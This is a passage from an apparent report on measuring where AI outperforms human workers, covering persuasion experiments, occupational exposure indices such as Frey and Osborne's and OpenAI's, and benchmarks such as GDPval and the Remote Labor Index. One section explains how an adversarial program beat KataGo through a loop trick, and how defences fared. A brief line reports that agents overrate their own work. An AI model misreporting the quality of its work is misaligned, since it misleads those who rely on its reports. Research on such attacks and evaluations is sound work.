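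The restricted comparison isn't fair for a campaign that sends text messages, since speed is part of what the campaign would be buying. It matters more for guessing what would happen in speech. Reading a 294-word reply aloud takes about two minutes, so an AI on the telephone couldn't deliver as many claims in the same time and might lose much of its advantage, though nobody tested that here.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. The design favoured AI in some respects, because everyone had to type, nobody could paste in prepared text, and the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked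 to. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well canvassers persuade people at the door.

The size of the lead also depends on when one measures it. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the opinion experiments, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which left AI ahead by 1.5 points. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

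### A lost game, partly won back

The board game Go seemed to have permanently left the set of tasks humans do better than AI in 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. Later programs became much stronger. Then, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. Their program played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's evaluation of any position. With less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, it learned to win 97% of games against a version much stronger than any human.

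The program that beat KataGo was not good at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it comfortably in games recorded under *Human games* on the project's website. Against KataGo, the program placed a small group of stones inside KataGo's territory, let KataGo surround it, and then surrounded KataGo's surrounding stones. Those stones form a loop, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% until a move or two before it loses the loop.

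Kellin Pelrine, another member of the team, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help. Pelrine was a strong amateur, one level below the top amateur ranking according to Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on a popular Go server. He also beat the program after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A top human player would almost never lose with that handicap.

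KataGo's developer, David Wu, began training it on positions with such loops, and the original attack soon stopped working. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each.

- Wu's training on loop positions had produced a stronger KataGo by May 2024. A new attacker still won 56% of games against it, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.
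- The researchers ran nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns to improve. The last attacker won 42% of games at the same search depth, having used about a quarter of the defender's computing.
- They also replaced KataGo's type of neural network. Wu had suggested that the old type, which passes information only between neighbouring points, counts the same empty points repeatedly as the count travels round a loop. A program with a different type, a vision transformer, reached the level of top humans but lost 78% of games to an adapted attacker, so the old design can't be the whole explanation.

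The defences increased the resources needed to develop new attacks, and defending against any one known attack took few resources. But none of the defences made the program as hard to fool as a human player.

People disagree about whether the attack put Go back among the things humans do better. The essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that the match score is what counts, just as a chess player who finds a winning line with a computer before the game has still won the game. A commenter replied that if someone finds the line by querying a simulated opponent millions of times, it is unclear who has beaten whom.

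Both can be right, because they judge performance by different criteria. The strongest Go programs of 2022 were better than any human in ordinary play, but did worse than a good amateur would against an opponent who knew the trick and wanted to win. Wu estimated that dangerous loops arise naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, so KataGo is still the better source of advice on a normal position. The worst case matters more in work where somebody is looking for the weak point, such as detecting fraud or defending a computer network. A high average score is poor evidence that AI has overtaken humans at such a task. Even if it has, humans can regain the lead when someone finds a new attack, then lose it again when the developer fixes the weakness.

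### People who use AI

In comparisons so far, the humans have mostly worked without AI, though fewer and fewer people work that way. Chess shows that a person with a machine can stay ahead of machines for a while after people alone have fallen behind. In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov played a match in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mix of people and programs, beating grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were skilled at deciding which program to trust in each position. Chess programs have since become so strong that a person who overrules one usually picks a worse move.

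Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, looked for the same pattern in 420 papers on people working with generative AI, which they used AI agents to find and read. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the experiments that also tested AI alone, however, the combination did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. An earlier review by the same team, mostly of older kinds of AI, had found a gain of 0.64 and a loss of 0.23 on the same two comparisons.

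The earlier review also found that the benefit of combining people and AI depends on which is stronger. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, the combination brought a gain of 0.46 over people alone where people were stronger, and a loss of 0.54 relative to AI alone where AI was stronger. That fits the chess example, in which human help is useful until the machine is far enough ahead. But these are averages over very different tasks, and only 171 of the 1,955 results in the new analysis include AI working alone. The team is also compared with whichever of two noisy scores turned out higher, which makes the standard slightly too high.

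A person working with a stronger AI can make the result worse by overruling it when it is right, and can also rely on it too much. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a decision-maker who has seen some of the same information as the AI but treats its advice as independent evidence. For example, a doctor and a program that examine the same scan may agree because of the same misleading shadow, and the doctor then becomes too confident. Assistance helps when the benefit of the AI's additional information outweighs the harm from this error. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though their data can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

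Some recent benchmarks let the human participants use AI from the start. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can build other AI agents for business tasks, gave two people a coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.8 and a soft limit of four hours. On most tasks, the better of the two human attempts beat the average of three successful attempts by an agent using the same model. This suggests that people still added something, although comparing their best attempt with the AI's average favors them.

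The right comparison depends on what a forecaster wants to know. Comparing AI with an unaided person shows how AI's abilities have grown. Comparing AI with a person using the same AI shows whether the person still improves the work, though whether it pays to employ them also depends on comparative advantage. The second comparison requires the same model on both sides, which is rare in real cases. MIT Technology Review's article *1万のAIエージェントがミレニアム懸賞問題を解決、人間の数学者に残る役割は？* describes two mathematicians who worked for a year with a publicly available model on one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems without reaching a complete solution. OpenAI then solved it in days with an internal model, about 10,000 AI agents and several million dollars. The models and budgets differed too much to tell whether the mathematicians would have improved on the agents' work.

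## Estimates of which work AI could do

Comparing people with AI under fair conditions is slow and expensive, and nobody has done it for all of O*NET's nearly 19,000 tasks. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports experienced workers' grades of AI's output on more than 6,000 of them. Most researchers who want a figure for the whole economy estimate exposure instead. They judge each piece of work without testing AI on it, then combine these judgments into an index of occupations.

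### Frey and Osborne's 47%

The best-known estimate, from Frey and Osborne's *The Future of Employment* (2013), is older than language models. The paper used four steps to estimate how many American jobs computers could take over.

1. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read O*NET's descriptions of 70 occupations and labelled each as automatable or not. To count as automatable, an occupation had to consist entirely of tasks that state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do, given enough data. They chose the 70 occupations they felt surest about.
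2. They picked nine O*NET variables to represent what machines found hard. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces stood for perception and manipulation. Originality and knowledge of fine arts stood for creative intelligence. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others stood for social intelligence.
3. They trained a classifier, a program that learns to predict labels, to predict the 70 labels from the nine variables.
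4. The classifier then gave all 702 occupations in their data a probability of automation. Frey and Osborne called 70% or more high risk, and found 47% of American employment in that group. Another 19% was at medium risk and 33% at low risk.

To check the classifier, they trained it on half of the labelled occupations, had it predict the other half, and repeated this a hundred times. Given a random pair of occupations, one labelled automatable and one labelled non-automatable, the classifier gives the automatable one the higher probability about 89% of the time. This shows that the experts' labels follow a consistent pattern in the nine variables, but the labels could still be wrong, since experts who shared a mistaken view of what is hard for machines could have produced equally predictable labels.

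The classifier sometimes disagreed with the experts, for example about waiters, whom the experts had labelled as not automatable. Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, think the classifier was proved right when a restaurant chain without waiters opened in 2016, but one chain is weak evidence about a whole occupation.

### Why the same labels also gave 9%

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities and kept the 70% threshold, but found only 9% of American jobs at high risk. They objected that Frey and Osborne treated everyone in an occupation as doing the same work. For example, Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, but only 24% of these clerks do their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople the probability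 was 92%, but only 4% do their jobs with neither.

Arntz and colleagues therefore used an OECD survey in which individual workers report what they do. They estimated how Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities vary with workers' tasks and other characteristics, then used the result to predict a probability for each worker. Two bookkeepers could get different probabilities if one spent more time cooperating with colleagues or influencing people.

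The gap between 47% and 9% also reflects a change of data. In *Revisiting the Risk of Automation*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2017) report a fall from 38% to 9% with everything else held equal. According to Policy Network, a think tank, Frey and Osborne's occupation-based approach gives the 38% in this comparison. Scoring individuals instead of occupations therefore accounts for 29 of the 38 percentage points between 47% and 9%. The other nine presumably come from the survey and its much broader occupational categories.

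Some of those 29 points may be a statistical effect. Predictions from a regression bunch towards the average because the regression explains only some of the differences between people. Suppose five workers have a 95% probability of automation and five have 5%, so half are at high risk. If the survey answers only partly distinguish the two groups, the regression might predict 65% for the first five and 35% for the others. The average is still 50%, but nobody is above the 70% threshold for high risk. Jobs below the threshold can also still have a substantial probability of automation. Osborne and Frey point out that a later OECD study using the same survey put 14% of jobs at high risk, yet the median job had a 48% probability of automation.

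They also objected that Arntz and colleagues' 9% estimate used sex, education and income as predictors, so a female taxi driver with a doctorate would look safer from self-driving cars than a man who has driven a taxi for decades. They added that firms can reorganise work to suit a machine. In 1900, farm labourers' tasks varied somewhat with soil and weather, but nearly all farm labourers in rich countries eventually got tractors.

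Arntz and colleagues were right that a bookkeeper still has meetings after software takes over the ledger. But their estimate that 9% of jobs are automatable adds no new evidence about what machines can do, because it depends on the same 70 hand-labeled occupations as Frey and Osborne's 47% estimate.

### Abilities and patents

Two other methods replaced the experts' verdict with records of what AI developers were working on. Felten and co-authors, in work published from 2018 onwards, linked AI applications such as image recognition and translation to the human abilities that O*NET lists. An occupation is more exposed if it relies more on abilities that AI applications resemble. In simplified form, its exposure is

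E = Σ aⱼwⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where aⱼ is how closely AI applications relate to ability j, and wⱼ is how much the occupation relies on that ability. Suppose written comprehension scores 0.8 and manual dexterity 0.1. An editor who relies on them in the ratio 9 to 1 has an exposure of 0.73, and a plumber who relies on them in the ratio 3 to 7 has an exposure of 0.31. The method doesn't look at what editors or plumbers do with these abilities, or at whether AI does it well.

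Webb instead measured how far the wording of patents overlaps with O*NET's task descriptions, and calculated separate scores for robots, software and AI. If many AI patents mention diagnosing disease, occupations that involve diagnosing disease get a higher AI exposure score. Patents are public, so anyone can check the evidence about the technology. But a patented invention may not work well or be worth using.

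### A rubric for language models

*GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, returned to human judgment but applied it to individual tasks, using a written rubric. Raters imagined a worker of average skill with access to OpenAI's most powerful language model. This model could handle about 2,000 words of input and knew no facts from the past year. Raters then gave each task one of three labels.

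- **No exposure (E0):** the model would not cut the time for the task by at least half at equal quality.
- **Direct exposure (E1):** the model alone would cut the time by at least half.
- **Exposure with added software (E2):** the model alone would not, but software that someone could build on top of it would.

The researchers merged a separate label for tasks that needed image capabilities into E2 for the analysis. They admit that the 50% threshold is somewhat arbitrary. They set it high because they guessed that real savings would fall short of their estimates.

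O*NET's eight tasks for travel agents show how the rubric works. The labels below are one plausible reading of it, not the researchers' own.

| Task | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Provide brochures and travel information | E1 | The model can write most of this from general knowledge |
| Settle destination, dates and budget with the customer | E2 | Software could suggest replies during the conversation |
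| Plan and sell tour packages | E2 | Needs current offers |
| Compute the cost | E2 | Needs current fares |
| Book transport and hotels | E2 | Needs a link to booking systems |
| Keep records on clients and suppliers | E2 | Needs access to the agency's files |
| Print or request tickets | E0 | Existing systems already do this quickly |
| Collect payment | E0 | Existing systems already do this quickly |

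Eloundou and colleagues summarise such labels in three measures. α is the share of tasks labelled E1. β also counts each E2 task as half, because someone still has to build the software. ζ counts E1 and E2 tasks fully. If the travel agent's eight tasks are weighted equally, α is 1/8 (12.5%), β is 3.5/8 (about 44%) and ζ is 6/8 (75%).

Another rater could reasonably give talking with customers an E0, because the rubric gives that score to tasks that need a high degree of human interaction. That change alone would lower β to 37.5% and ζ to 62.5%.

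The main estimates for the United States were that a language model alone could halve the time for about 15% of tasks, and that added software would raise this to between 47% and 56%. Measured by β, about 80% of workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. By the human ratings, the share of workers in occupations with at least half of their tasks exposed was 3% when added software was not counted and 49% when it was counted in full.

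People and GPT-4 agreed 80.8% of the time on whether a task was directly exposed. But each labelled only about 15% of tasks as directly exposed, and two raters who picked 15% at random would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between their labels was 0.22, and the published figures imply that GPT-4 picked only about a third of the tasks that people picked. The correlation was higher (0.65) when E2 tasks counted too. Agreement was also better on averages for whole occupations, where errors on single tasks partly cancel out. The ranking of occupations is therefore more reliable than the list of exposed tasks, which is what a forecaster would need to count tasks.

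### What the indices of 2025 and 2026 changed

In *Generative AI and Jobs*, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025) refined the 2023 global index of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, using Polish task data, a survey of workers and expert reviews. According to Harrington, in *What ILO's Global Index tells us about GenAI and jobs*, the material covers nearly 30,000 tasks and includes more than 50,000 human assessments, a much broader base of human opinion than OpenAI's small group of raters.

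The ILO also replaced the single cut-off with four levels of exposure. *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* (Párraga Pérez, 2025) reports that about 25% of the world's workers are in occupations with some exposure, but only 3.3% are in the highest level. Aix-Marseille University's *Generative AI and Jobs* reports that the exposed share is 11% in low-income countries and 34% in rich ones, because the kinds of jobs people have differ between them. The title of UN News' *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025) uses the 25% figure but adds that the real risk is transformation, not replacement.

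*The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and other institutions, measured skills instead of tasks and wages instead of workers. The researchers catalogued more than 13,000 AI tools and matched them with over 32,000 skills. A skill counts as automatable if a language model can use an existing tool to perform it. By this measure, AI could technically perform skills worth 11.7% of American wages, or about $1.2 trillion. The figure was only 2.2% ($211 billion) for computing and technology occupations, where AI use is already visible. The index leaves out robots, and the researchers warn that it doesn't predict job losses.

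Checking existing tools is better than imagining software that someone might build, but the test is still loose because one demonstration in one context is enough for a skill to count everywhere. The researchers also compared the 2.2% index with records of how much people in each state use Claude, and both rankings put 69% of states in the same one of three groups. This comparison is not evidence for the 11.7% figure, which it did not test.

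*GPTs are GPTs* estimates which tasks a language model could speed up now or with added software. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* estimates which tasks AI could learn through reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a system tries a task repeatedly and gets a reward for success. The second estimate is closer to what a forecaster wants to know, though it still comes from a language model's judgment.

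Mouchel and colleagues updated the rubric in November 2026 for a system that can browse the web and work in ordinary office software with the user's permission. They also varied the weight given to exposure that depends on software nobody has built yet, which Eloundou and colleagues had set at one half. The table shows how many Americans, in millions, work in occupations with exposure above 50%.

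| Credit for E2 tasks | GPT-4's ratings from 2023 | New ratings from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| Half | 36.2 | 39.0 |
| Full | 74.1 | 48.7 |

The number of exposed workers more than doubles between the two sets of ratings if tasks that need unbuilt software get no credit, but falls by a third if they get full credit. The 2026 models labelled fewer tasks as needing added software (12% to 24%, compared with 41% in 2023), and most of them rated more tasks as ones AI could speed up on its own. Data can't settle how much credit is correct, because that depends on how much software that doesn't exist yet should count today. Someone who extrapolates from these two dates could therefore forecast either a rise or a fall, depending on the credit they choose.

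### How far the indices agree

*Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) builds an exposure index from the ratings of nine language models and compares how it ranks workers with how older measures rank them. A rank correlation of 1 means two measures put workers in the same order, 0 means the rankings are unrelated, and −1 means the order is reversed.

| Older measure | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
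| Felten and co-authors, abilities (2021) | 0.80 |
| Eloundou and colleagues, human raters | 0.76 |
| Eloundou and colleagues, GPT-4 | 0.75 |
| Webb, AI patents | 0.31 |
| Webb, software patents | 0.00 |
| Webb, robot patents | −0.47 |

Indices of robot exposure also agree fairly well with one another. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) finds correlations of 0.70 to 0.79 between three of them, while its own index is negatively correlated with the language-model indices. A roofer or an editor can therefore rate as highly exposed to AI or barely exposed, depending on whether the index covers robots or language models.

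Studies seem to disagree about Felten's index. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.83 between it and exposure to language models, but Eloundou and colleagues found almost no relation. In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025), the relation is slightly negative in the main comparison. The likely explanation is that these last two studies put several older indices into one regression. The result for Felten's index then measures only what it adds to the others, which can be close to zero even if it ranks occupations in much the same order. Eloundou and colleagues also used the 2018 version of the index.

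Agreement between language-model indices is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of them use O*NET's task statements, a rubric based on the 2023 one, and models trained on similar text. If these models make the same mistake about what court reporters do, all the indices will contain it.

### How the old rankings turned out

Osborne and Frey wrote in 2018 that their study "wasn't even a prediction" and did not address the pace of automation. But the 2013 paper described high-risk jobs as potentially automatable over "perhaps a decade or two", and treated its probability scale as a rough timeline. On that timeline, transport, production and office work would be automated first. Automation would then slow while engineers worked on making machines more dexterous, and creative and social work would resist automation longest.

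This order has held up poorly, even for one of the paper's own examples. Frey and Osborne expected dishwashers to be easier to automate than public relations specialists, because washing dishes takes little social intelligence. Ten years later, the human raters for *GPTs are GPTs* put public relations specialists among the five most exposed occupations, with a β of 81%. Dishwashers were among 34 occupations with no exposed tasks.

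Estimates for creative work moved in the same direction. Frey and Osborne thought the main obstacle to automating it was that people can't state their creative values clearly enough to put them into a program. Language models learn from examples of human writing and from people's choices between outputs, so nobody has to state the values. By 2023 writers and authors had a β of 82.5%, and the human raters thought a language model alone could halve the time needed for 69% of the tasks of poets, lyricists and creative writers. Hackenburg and colleagues found that in typed conversation AI is now better than champion debaters at persuasion, another of the nine supposed bottlenecks.

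Frey and Osborne's probabilities could still be right despite these reversals, because they asked whether machines could do every task in an occupation, while Eloundou and colleagues asked whether a language model could save time on some of them. Public relations specialists still have jobs, and the two-decade forecast period that began in 2013 runs until 2033. Frey and Osborne's expectation for office work also looks better, since clerical jobs are among the most exposed in the ILO's index. But a person who chose a career in 2013 because creative and social tasks seemed too hard for machines relied on a ranking that failed within ten years.

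Felten's index did better. Its 2021 version, published before ChatGPT, ranks occupations in much the same order as the later language-model indices. Linking AI to broad abilities such as comprehension may have helped, because those links still made sense when a new kind of system appeared. However, this compares the index only with other estimates, not with what AI has done.

Even the ratings from 2023 are becoming outdated. Mouchel and colleagues' adjusted index, which gives more weight to models whose ratings match how people use Claude, lowers the exposure of court reporters from 96% to 21% and raises that of paralegals from 53% to 86%. The figure for court reporters fell because the new ratings give more weight to their need to work in real time, not because AI became worse at transcribing speech in those three years. That change in weight could itself turn out to be a mistake. The old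 ratings are also a poor guide to which exposed tasks people would hand over first. Among tasks that GPT-4 had labelled E1 or E2, its labels were only slightly better than chance at identifying those for which people now use Claude.

### What a rising index measures

Exposure can rise even if AI hasn't overtaken people at any task. In the travel agent example, suppose the standard chatbot gains the ability to browse the web and work in the agency's booking system. Five tasks could then move from E2 to E1, and β would rise from 44% to 75%, even though nobody had compared the AI's bookings with an agent's. ζ would stay at 75% because it already included these tasks as ones that AI could speed up with the right software.

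An index can also rise because of how it measures progress. *Revisiting the occupational impact of AI in the generative AI era* (2026), from the European Commission's research service, links 352 AI benchmarks to 14 cognitive abilities and 127 occupations. It finds that exposure to AI rose exponentially across all occupational groups between 2008 and 2024. But the index gives more weight to benchmarks that get more attention from AI researchers, so a burst of papers on reading comprehension would raise the exposure of jobs that involve reading, even if AI's scores improved only a little.

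An index can also stay the same while AI improves. GPT-4 labelled 86 occupations, including accountants and journalists, as fully exposed on the broadest measure, so their scores on that measure can't go higher. If AI did a third of a task better than any human and saved a third of the time, the task would still count as unexposed because the saving is below one half.

The point at which AI overtakes people at a task is especially easy to miss with exposure labels. Suppose a lawyer needs four hours to write a memo, but with a language model gets a draft in ten minutes and spends an hour and a half correcting it. The task is labeled E1, or directly exposed, although the lawyer is clearly better at it than the model. A few years later, the model's memos are better than the lawyer's and need no correction, but the label is still E1. Someone would have to compare the memos to notice the change.

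## Tests of AI against working professionals

Three tests hold AI to the standard of people who do the work for a living. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected real pieces of work from professionals in 44 occupations, gave the same assignments to AI models, and had other members of each profession choose between the results. A second test uses whole projects from the freelance market, and in a third, a research organisation tries to hand its own work to AI. In early 2026 the best models were level with professionals on GDPval, failed about 96% of the freelance projects, and completed none of the research organisation's tasks.

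### GDPval: one piece of work at a time

The OpenAI researchers began with the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total pay among those done mainly on a computer. They counted an occupation as computer-based if GPT-4o classed at least 60% of its O*NET tasks as digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. The computer-work requirement excluded roofer's helpers and dishwashers, which were both in Nilsson's sample of jobs.

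The people who wrote the tasks had at least four years' experience, and 14 on average. Each wrote a request based on their own work, attached any files needed, and supplied the finished product, such as a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. The published results come from a subset of 220, or five per occupation. Half of these take an expert five hours or less, and the longest takes 100 hours.

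Graders from the same occupation saw the request, the files and the unlabelled results, then ranked the results. Each model attempted every task three times and three graders judged each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took more than an hour on average, so scoring one model took at least 2,000 hours of professional time. The grading was not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and xAI's Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

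In September 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 led, with graders judging its work at least as good as the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons. Much of its lead came from appearance, such as slide layout. GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly, and came first on plain text, while Claude came first on PDFs, spreadsheets and presentations. Over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. A longer prompt telling it to check its files before submitting them removed the squares and, together with other formatting fixes, raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. Scores therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model.

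When GPT-5 lost a comparison, its work was often still usable. The researchers asked other experts to rate how serious the failures were in a sample of the tasks it had lost. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% for catastrophic failures, such as a wrong diagnosis. In another 23%, the new expert, unlike the first, preferred the AI's work. In the remaining half or so, the expert found the AI's work usable but weaker than the human's.

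### What parity on GDPval means

By February 2026, GPT-5.2 had matched the experts on GDPval and Claude Opus 4.6 had probably gone further, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). AI had gone from just behind professionals to level with them in about five months. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI progress and also tries to automate its own work.

Parity is easy to confuse with a win-or-tie rate of 50%. Suppose graders prefer the AI's work in 40 of 100 comparisons, prefer the human's in 45 and call 15 ties. The AI's win-or-tie rate is 55%, but graders still prefer the human more often. If T is the share of ties, parity comes at a win-or-tie rate of

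50% + T/2

or 57.5% in this example. The benchmark's public leaderboard gives both a win rate and a rate that includes ties, and Epoch AI shows the plain win rate by default. Someone who takes one figure from 2025 and the other from 2026 could see a jump, or miss one, that comes only from the treatment of ties.

Another version of the test, GDPval-AA, can't show parity with professionals because the testing firm that runs it, Artificial Analysis, compares models' work only with other models' work. If a new model beats an old one in 70% of comparisons, it is better than the old one, but both could be above the professionals or both below. Patwardhan and colleagues had suggested replacing the human baseline with increasingly strong models so that the test could always measure further improvement. That is sensible for ranking models, but the results no longer help track which tasks humans still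 do better.

A model can be useful well before it reaches parity, and the GDPval researchers estimated how useful. Suppose an expert asks the model for a draft, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the draft isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's working time, R the time to review its draft, w the chance that the draft is better than the expert's own work, and H the time the expert needs alone. On average H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 worked about 90 times as fast as the experts and had a w of 39%, which gives about 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. GPT-4o, with a w of 12.5%, would have made the expert slower, at about 464 minutes. Since M is tiny, the arrangement saves time once w exceeds R/H, or about 27%.

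These estimates are rough. They count every draft that loses to the expert's work as worthless, although about half of those drafts were usable. On the other hand, they leave out the cost of a catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses.

The 220 tasks also cover a small part of what people do. They draw on 208 of O*NET's nearly 19,000 task statements, and the researchers excluded physical work, work that depends on extensive unwritten knowledge, and anything that requires talking to other people. AI performance on the included tasks also varied by sector. In September 2025 the strongest models were near parity with professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, but every model did badly in some other sectors. A model can therefore reach parity on average while humans still do many of the tasks better.

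### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) comes from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes it as 240 projects from the freelance market in 23 fields, totaling over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000. The average project therefore took a person at least 25 hours and was worth over $580. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same brief. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good.

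The briefs are more varied than office work. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned around a marquise-cut stone, delivered as a 3D model with photorealistic pictures in rose and yellow gold. Another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company, timed to a recorded voice. A third supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and asked for a clean plan, furniture layouts and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom.

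The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* compares the results so far. The last column converts each rate into a number of projects.

| AI system | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at release, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

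The rise is too large to be luck in the choice of projects. With 240 projects, the 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 5% for the first result and about 12% to 21% for Fable 5. Fable 5's rate was first published as 16.1%, and the Center for AI Safety's account of the results gives no reason for the change. Four projects may have lacked a usable grade at first, with the number of successes staying the same, because 16.1% is not a whole number of projects out of 240 but is 38 out of 236.

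Fable 5 still failed five out of six projects. The ring it made was far better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. According to the Center for AI Safety, a client would have rejected its ring, advertisement and floor plan.

The test setup changed along with the models. For the three newest models, the testers used Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, and added a tool for operating a desktop by viewing the screen, clicking and typing. Each agent had a Linux computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a powerful graphics processor where the work required one. A second AI agent, acting as a demanding client, opened the files, checked them against the brief and sent the work back until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The testers found this review especially useful because agents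 tend to overrate their own work.

The published results include no older model in the new setup, so they don't show how much of the rise from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 came from the model and how much from the critic, the software and the budget. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is cleaner because both ran in the new setup, and the rate still nearly doubled. Their budgets differed, at $50 per project for Opus 4.8 and $150 for Fable 5. But Fable 5 costs more per token (the small chunks of text by which developers charge), and the testers set both limits so that most projects would finish before reaching them.

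A list of what humans do better than the best available AI should test the AI with the best available tools, so the better setup makes 15.8% the right kind of figure for mid-2026. But the 2.5% from 2025 probably understates what that year's models could have done with the same setup, so the true rise was probably somewhat smaller than the published one.

On the RLI, each model's success rate is flat or rises slightly as the time a professional needs goes up. This also complicates the common practice of measuring AI progress by task length. METR's time horizons, for example, summarise an AI's ability by the length of task it can complete, which makes sense if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Transcribing a piece of music or playtesting a video game may be quick for a skilled person and still beyond AI, while current models finish in minutes some digital art and programming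 tasks that would take a person hours.

GDPval found the opposite pattern, with models doing best on tasks of under two hours and their win rates falling steadily as tasks got longer. The two findings are compatible if length matters mainly among tasks of a similar kind. A report on twelve companies is harder to get right than a report on one, but length is a poor guide to whether a three-hour music transcription job is harder for a model than a thirty-hour programming job. GDPval's results also mix occupations, though, so testing this explanation would require comparing short and long tasks within each kind of work.

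### AI judges and human judges

Paying people to inspect 240 projects for every new model is expensive, so the RLI team built an AI judge. It opened both sets of files in the relevant programs, inspected them as a client might, and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The team adjusted the judge's strictness on four earlier systems until its overall acceptance rate matched the human evaluators' 3.3%, then tried it on two models the judge had not seen.

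| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier systems | 3.3% | about 3% | about 1× |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3× |

A low error rate is enough to do this when nearly all the work is bad. If the judge accepted every GPT-5.5 project that the humans accepted, it would have reached 17.9% by wrongly accepting only about one in eight of the rest. On a test where AI succeeds half the time, the same error rate would raise the score from 50% to about 56%.

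The judge still ranked the models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so it could help a developer choose between two versions of an agent. It is risky to use for forecasting because its error grew as the models improved. Someone relying on it would have seen the automation rate jump to nearly 19% before Fable 5 arrived.

The Center for AI Safety blames the AI judge's weak computer skills. For the bathroom project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A client who opened the 3D model would notice at once. An AI judge that struggles with 3D software may look only at the picture, and newer AI models produce better pictures. Because the judge has the same weakness as the AI it is grading, it misses the faults that AI is most likely to produce.

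GDPval's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% rate at which the experts agreed with one another. But these rates don't show whether the grader's errors favour AI. A grader whose errors all favour AI can agree with experts as often as one whose errors cancel out, yet it would distort the win rate. Patwardhan and colleagues offer their grader as a cheap substitute but still recommend human experts.

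The 71% figure is also a reason for caution about human judges. Professionals disagree about which of two pieces of work is better, and random disagreement pulls a win rate towards 50%. Suppose there are no ties, AI work is truly better in 10% of cases, and graders pick the worse piece 20% of the time. The measured win rate is then 26%. Models therefore look closer to parity than they are, whether they are below it or above it.

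### Epoch AI's trials on its own work

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, ran a less formal test. He picked three tasks that he or his colleagues had done, spent 30 to 60 minutes getting AI to attempt each one, and predicted when AI would succeed at it. He counted an attempt as a success if he would be happy to use the result.

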